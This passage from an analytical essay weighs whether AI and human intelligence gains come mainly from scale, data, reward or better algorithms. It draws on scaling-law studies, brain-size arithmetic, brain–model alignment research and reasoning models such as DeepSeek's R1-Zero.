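| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| A better balance of size and data | 3.7× |
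| Everything else counted | 2.6× |

The first two gains grow with scale and account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains are added. The 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. The improvement from 8 to 29 was measured directly, so it is much more reliable.

This result gives Yudkowsky's account of evolution a counterpart in AI, because the Transformer made added computation more useful. Christiano guessed in 2021 that LSTMs lagged behind Transformers by only about a factor of three. He meant LSTMs with continued improvements, and Gundlach and colleagues used a basic one, so the comparison isn't exact. But they found a gap that widens with scale, which is a different kind of advantage from a constant factor of three. One commentator on the debate argued that without the Transformer,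 a developer who spent millions on a giant LSTM would have seen so little benefit that the race to build larger models would never have started.

The second gain in the table is different because it required no new kind of network. Developers stopped making models too large for their training data, so a supporter of the mapping could fairly credit the gain to experience.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For a given developer and release period, ten times the computation would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69% correct. Over the whole study period, shared improvements in technique had the same effect on scores as a 7.5-fold increase in computation, while the computation used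 for the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to computation.

Technique mattered much more below the frontier. The computation major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and one model could be 40 times as efficient as another even from the same company. Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets as technique, but those belong under experience, so some of this technique isn't algorithmic in Yudkowsky's sense.

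Their study supports the AI part of Shulman's argument for the best models up to early 2025, but it probably overstates the effect of computation. If an invention helps mainly in large models, its benefit will look like an effect of computation in their analysis. Similarly, a comparison of species can't separate the benefit of extra neurons from the benefit of better algorithms in animals that have more neurons. The study also begins in 2022, when the Transformer was already standard, so it can't measure the Transformer's contribution.

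Laboratories' own explanations are harder to interpret. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind attributed the unexpectedly high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and organizational investment. By the end of November, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (roughly, "Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", 2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. His statement favors neither side, because such an AI could help by selecting data, designing rewards or inventing algorithms.

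### The formula applied to a brain

If each of the human brain's 100 trillion (10^14) or more synapses counts as a parameter, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends at least

10^14 × 20 = 2 × 10^15 tokens

At ten tokens per second, day and night, a person would need about six million years (2 × 10^14 seconds) to take in 2 × 10^15 tokens. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds and so has received about 10^10 tokens at that rate, or one for every 10,000 synapses.

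Ten tokens per second is a guess, and it is high if only language is counted. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on human-sized amounts of text, uses 100 million words as a rough estimate of what a child has heard by age 13, or one word every four seconds. Laboratories rarely disclose how much data their best models use, but Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. That is over 250,000 times as much language as the child has heard.

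Children also see, touch and move. To reach 20 tokens per synapse by age 30, a person would need about two million tokens per second. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits per second, which makes up much of the shortfall if all of it is counted. But most of what the eye sends is nearly the same as what it sent a moment before. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman also showed in the 1980s that children born blind learn to speak well, so vision can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

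The loss formula gives a total loss of 2.28 for a network with 10^14 parameters trained on 10^10 tokens of text, clearly worse than Chinchilla's. The size term contributes only 0.007 of this, and the data term 0.458. With a third as many parameters, roughly the difference between a human and a chimpanzee brain, the loss would rise by just 0.003. Tripling the parameters would thus remove less than 1% of the avoidable loss, while ten times the data would remove more than half.

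Taken literally, the AI scaling law therefore implies that brain size hardly matters and experience matters enormously. This fits Cannell's view that culture gave people far better data, but contradicts Christiano's view that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. However, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for the few models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and a brain has far fewer than that, so the calculation is poor evidence that brain size is unimportant. Still, anyone who cites AI scaling laws as evidence that a bigger brain made us clever has to explain why the laws should hold for brains in general but be wrong about the importance of size.

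### Why people need so little data

One explanation is that brains have a better learning algorithm and learn more from each experience. Size alone can't account for the difference if the formula is even roughly right. An infinitely large model would still need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, only about a sevenfold reduction from what Chinchilla used. Byrnes and Shulman both think brains learn more efficiently than current models.

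A direct comparison of how much data a child and a language model need exaggerates the difference, because they don't learn the same things. A current model can answer questions about medicine, law and chemistry in dozens of languages, and much of its training data covers facts that no child knows. A fairer test would measure how much text each needs to learn grammar, or the rules of an unfamiliar game.

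Another explanation is that evolution gave the brain a head start. Hundreds of millions of years of animal life contain far more experience than the six million years in the calculation. The genome is far too small to pass on the results of training the way copying a model does, but it can pass on wiring rules, innate rewards and the rules by which synapses learn. If the learning rules make the difference, this is the same as the first explanation, except that the rules came from evolution. If innate rewards make the difference, by directing a baby's attention to faces and voices, the head start is part of Shulman's third input, reward.

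The last possibility is that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter doesn't apply to animals. Developers use it to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data, but animals didn't evolve to minimize computation. If an extra year of childhood reduces an animal's fitness more than extra synapses do, selection should favor a large brain that learns from little data. AI developers depart from the rule in the opposite direction, training a smaller model on more data, when they want a model that needs less computation to run.

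This explains the brain's strange ratio of experience to synapses well, so the ratio need not mean that the brain is badly designed or badly undertrained. It doesn't explain how a person learns so much from so little, because the loss formula makes no assumption about which resources evolution conserved. Some of that remaining difference probably comes from a better learning algorithm, whether evolution encoded it as a rule for changing synapses or as an architecture that suits the world. This supports the algorithms view as an account of how brains differ from today's AI, but it is much weaker evidence about how humans differ from chimpanzees, since the two species may well share the algorithm.

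### Whether better models become more like brains

The analogy between AI models and brains is more plausible if both arrive at similar solutions. *Alignment between Brains and AI*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared the internal activity of 630 models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Models that performed better resembled the brain more closely. The correlation between performance and resemblance was 0.89 among language models and 0.53 among vision models. The resemblance appeared early in training and predicted later performance better than performance predicted later resemblance.

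The language result is less direct than it looks because the people were viewing pictures, so their scans reflect the meaning of what they saw more than how they process sentences. Similar activity in a model and a brain also doesn't imply that they learned in similar ways. Two students can reach the same understanding of geometry even if one needed a thousand times as many exercises.

Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 vision models of different sizes on different amounts of data and compared them with recordings from the visual systems of monkeys and people. As the models grew, their choices kept becoming more like people's, but their match with neural activity levelled off. Scaling up known designs apparently doesn't reproduce everything the brain's visual system does, though noise in the recordings also limits how good a match can be.

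### The signs named in 2021

Yudkowsky's test was whether GPT-type systems would stop improving until somebody changed their architecture. He considered GPT-3 noticeable evidence for the opposing view, that scaling drives progress, but said that if GPT-4 didn't scale impressively, that would be stronger evidence against it. He would not have been very surprised if GPT-4 had seemed hardly smarter than GPT-3 in conversation, though he thought the trend was more likely to break at some point before GPT-6.

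GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and was a large improvement. By December 2026, the best systems often completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. They still used the Transformer. Its most important design change, mixture-of-experts, roughly doubles efficiency according to the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, which is far less than the gain from the Transformer itself. The predicted stall had not happened, so Yudkowsky's test doesn't support the idea that humans needed a recent architectural innovation. It doesn't refute the idea either, because human evolution may have gone differently.

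Some people who had promoted scaling became less confident in it. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that another age of research was beginning. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to help but not to transform what AI can do. His forecast is hard to check because laboratories kept increasing computation and changing their methods at the same time.

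The sign Shulman described was a sharp break in the error curves for programming or Putnam problems, caused by one discovery with far more impact than the Transformer. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, came closest to such a break. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its first reasoning model, o1, solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier GPT-4o. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

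Progress in programming looks more like an acceleration than a sudden jump. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in March 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

A jump in test scores is also weaker evidence than a jump in the error curve. In a long chain of reasoning like the one in Millidge's example, smooth improvement in each step can produce a sudden increase in the number of problems solved. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training. They estimate that the Transformer was equivalent to a 77-fold increase at 2017 computing budgets. On that measure, reasoning models fall well short of the discovery Shulman described, although the tenfold figure is an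 average across tasks and the effect on mathematics was larger.

### A new algorithm or the third input

Reasoning models matter to the debate even if they don't meet Shulman's condition, because reward training produced most of their advantage. The clearest example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek took an existing language model and rewarded it mainly for correct answers, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on the same American competition rose from 16% to 71%. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reward training used only 3.75% as much computation as the original training.

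Size, architecture and the original data stayed the same, so none of them can explain the improvement. Shulman suggested in 2021 that people differ in their motivation to follow a chain of thought, and R1-Zero is one of the closest AI counterparts to any of his suggestions about biology. Its chains of thought grew much longer during training because longer reasoning led to more rewards. Cheng and colleagues' finding that reward training mostly changes which strategy a model chooses also fits Shulman's suggestion.

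The case for calling it a new algorithm is that the reward was not new. Programs had learned from winning and losing games for decades, and a rule that gives one point for a correct answer would have been easy to write in 2017. Developers lacked a capable language model to start from and a stable way to train it by reward. Khatri and colleagues' experiments show that the training method matters, since changes to it alone moved the ceiling by nine percentage points. Longer reasoning also uses more computation on every question, an extra input that neither side's list clearly includes.

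The evidence fits Shulman's description somewhat better. Nine points is a substantial gain, but much smaller than the 55 points R1-Zero gained from reward training as a whole. The two figures come from different models and tests, however. The basic method of making rewarded actions more likely also dates from the early 1990s. Much of the novelty lay in applying a simple reward to a large model already trained on a great deal of text, which combined all three of Shulman's inputs.

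That judgment depends on what counts as an input and what counts as an algorithm, which nobody specified in 2021. Yudkowsky declined to say which innovations he would count, so his supporters could now claim reasoning models as the discovery he expected, and Shulman's could claim them as the third input. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by training two copies of a current language model on the same problems and rewards, one with a reinforcement learning method from before 2020 and the other with the best method of 2026. The more of the gain the old method produced, the more credit would belong to the reward and the model rather than to the learning algorithm.
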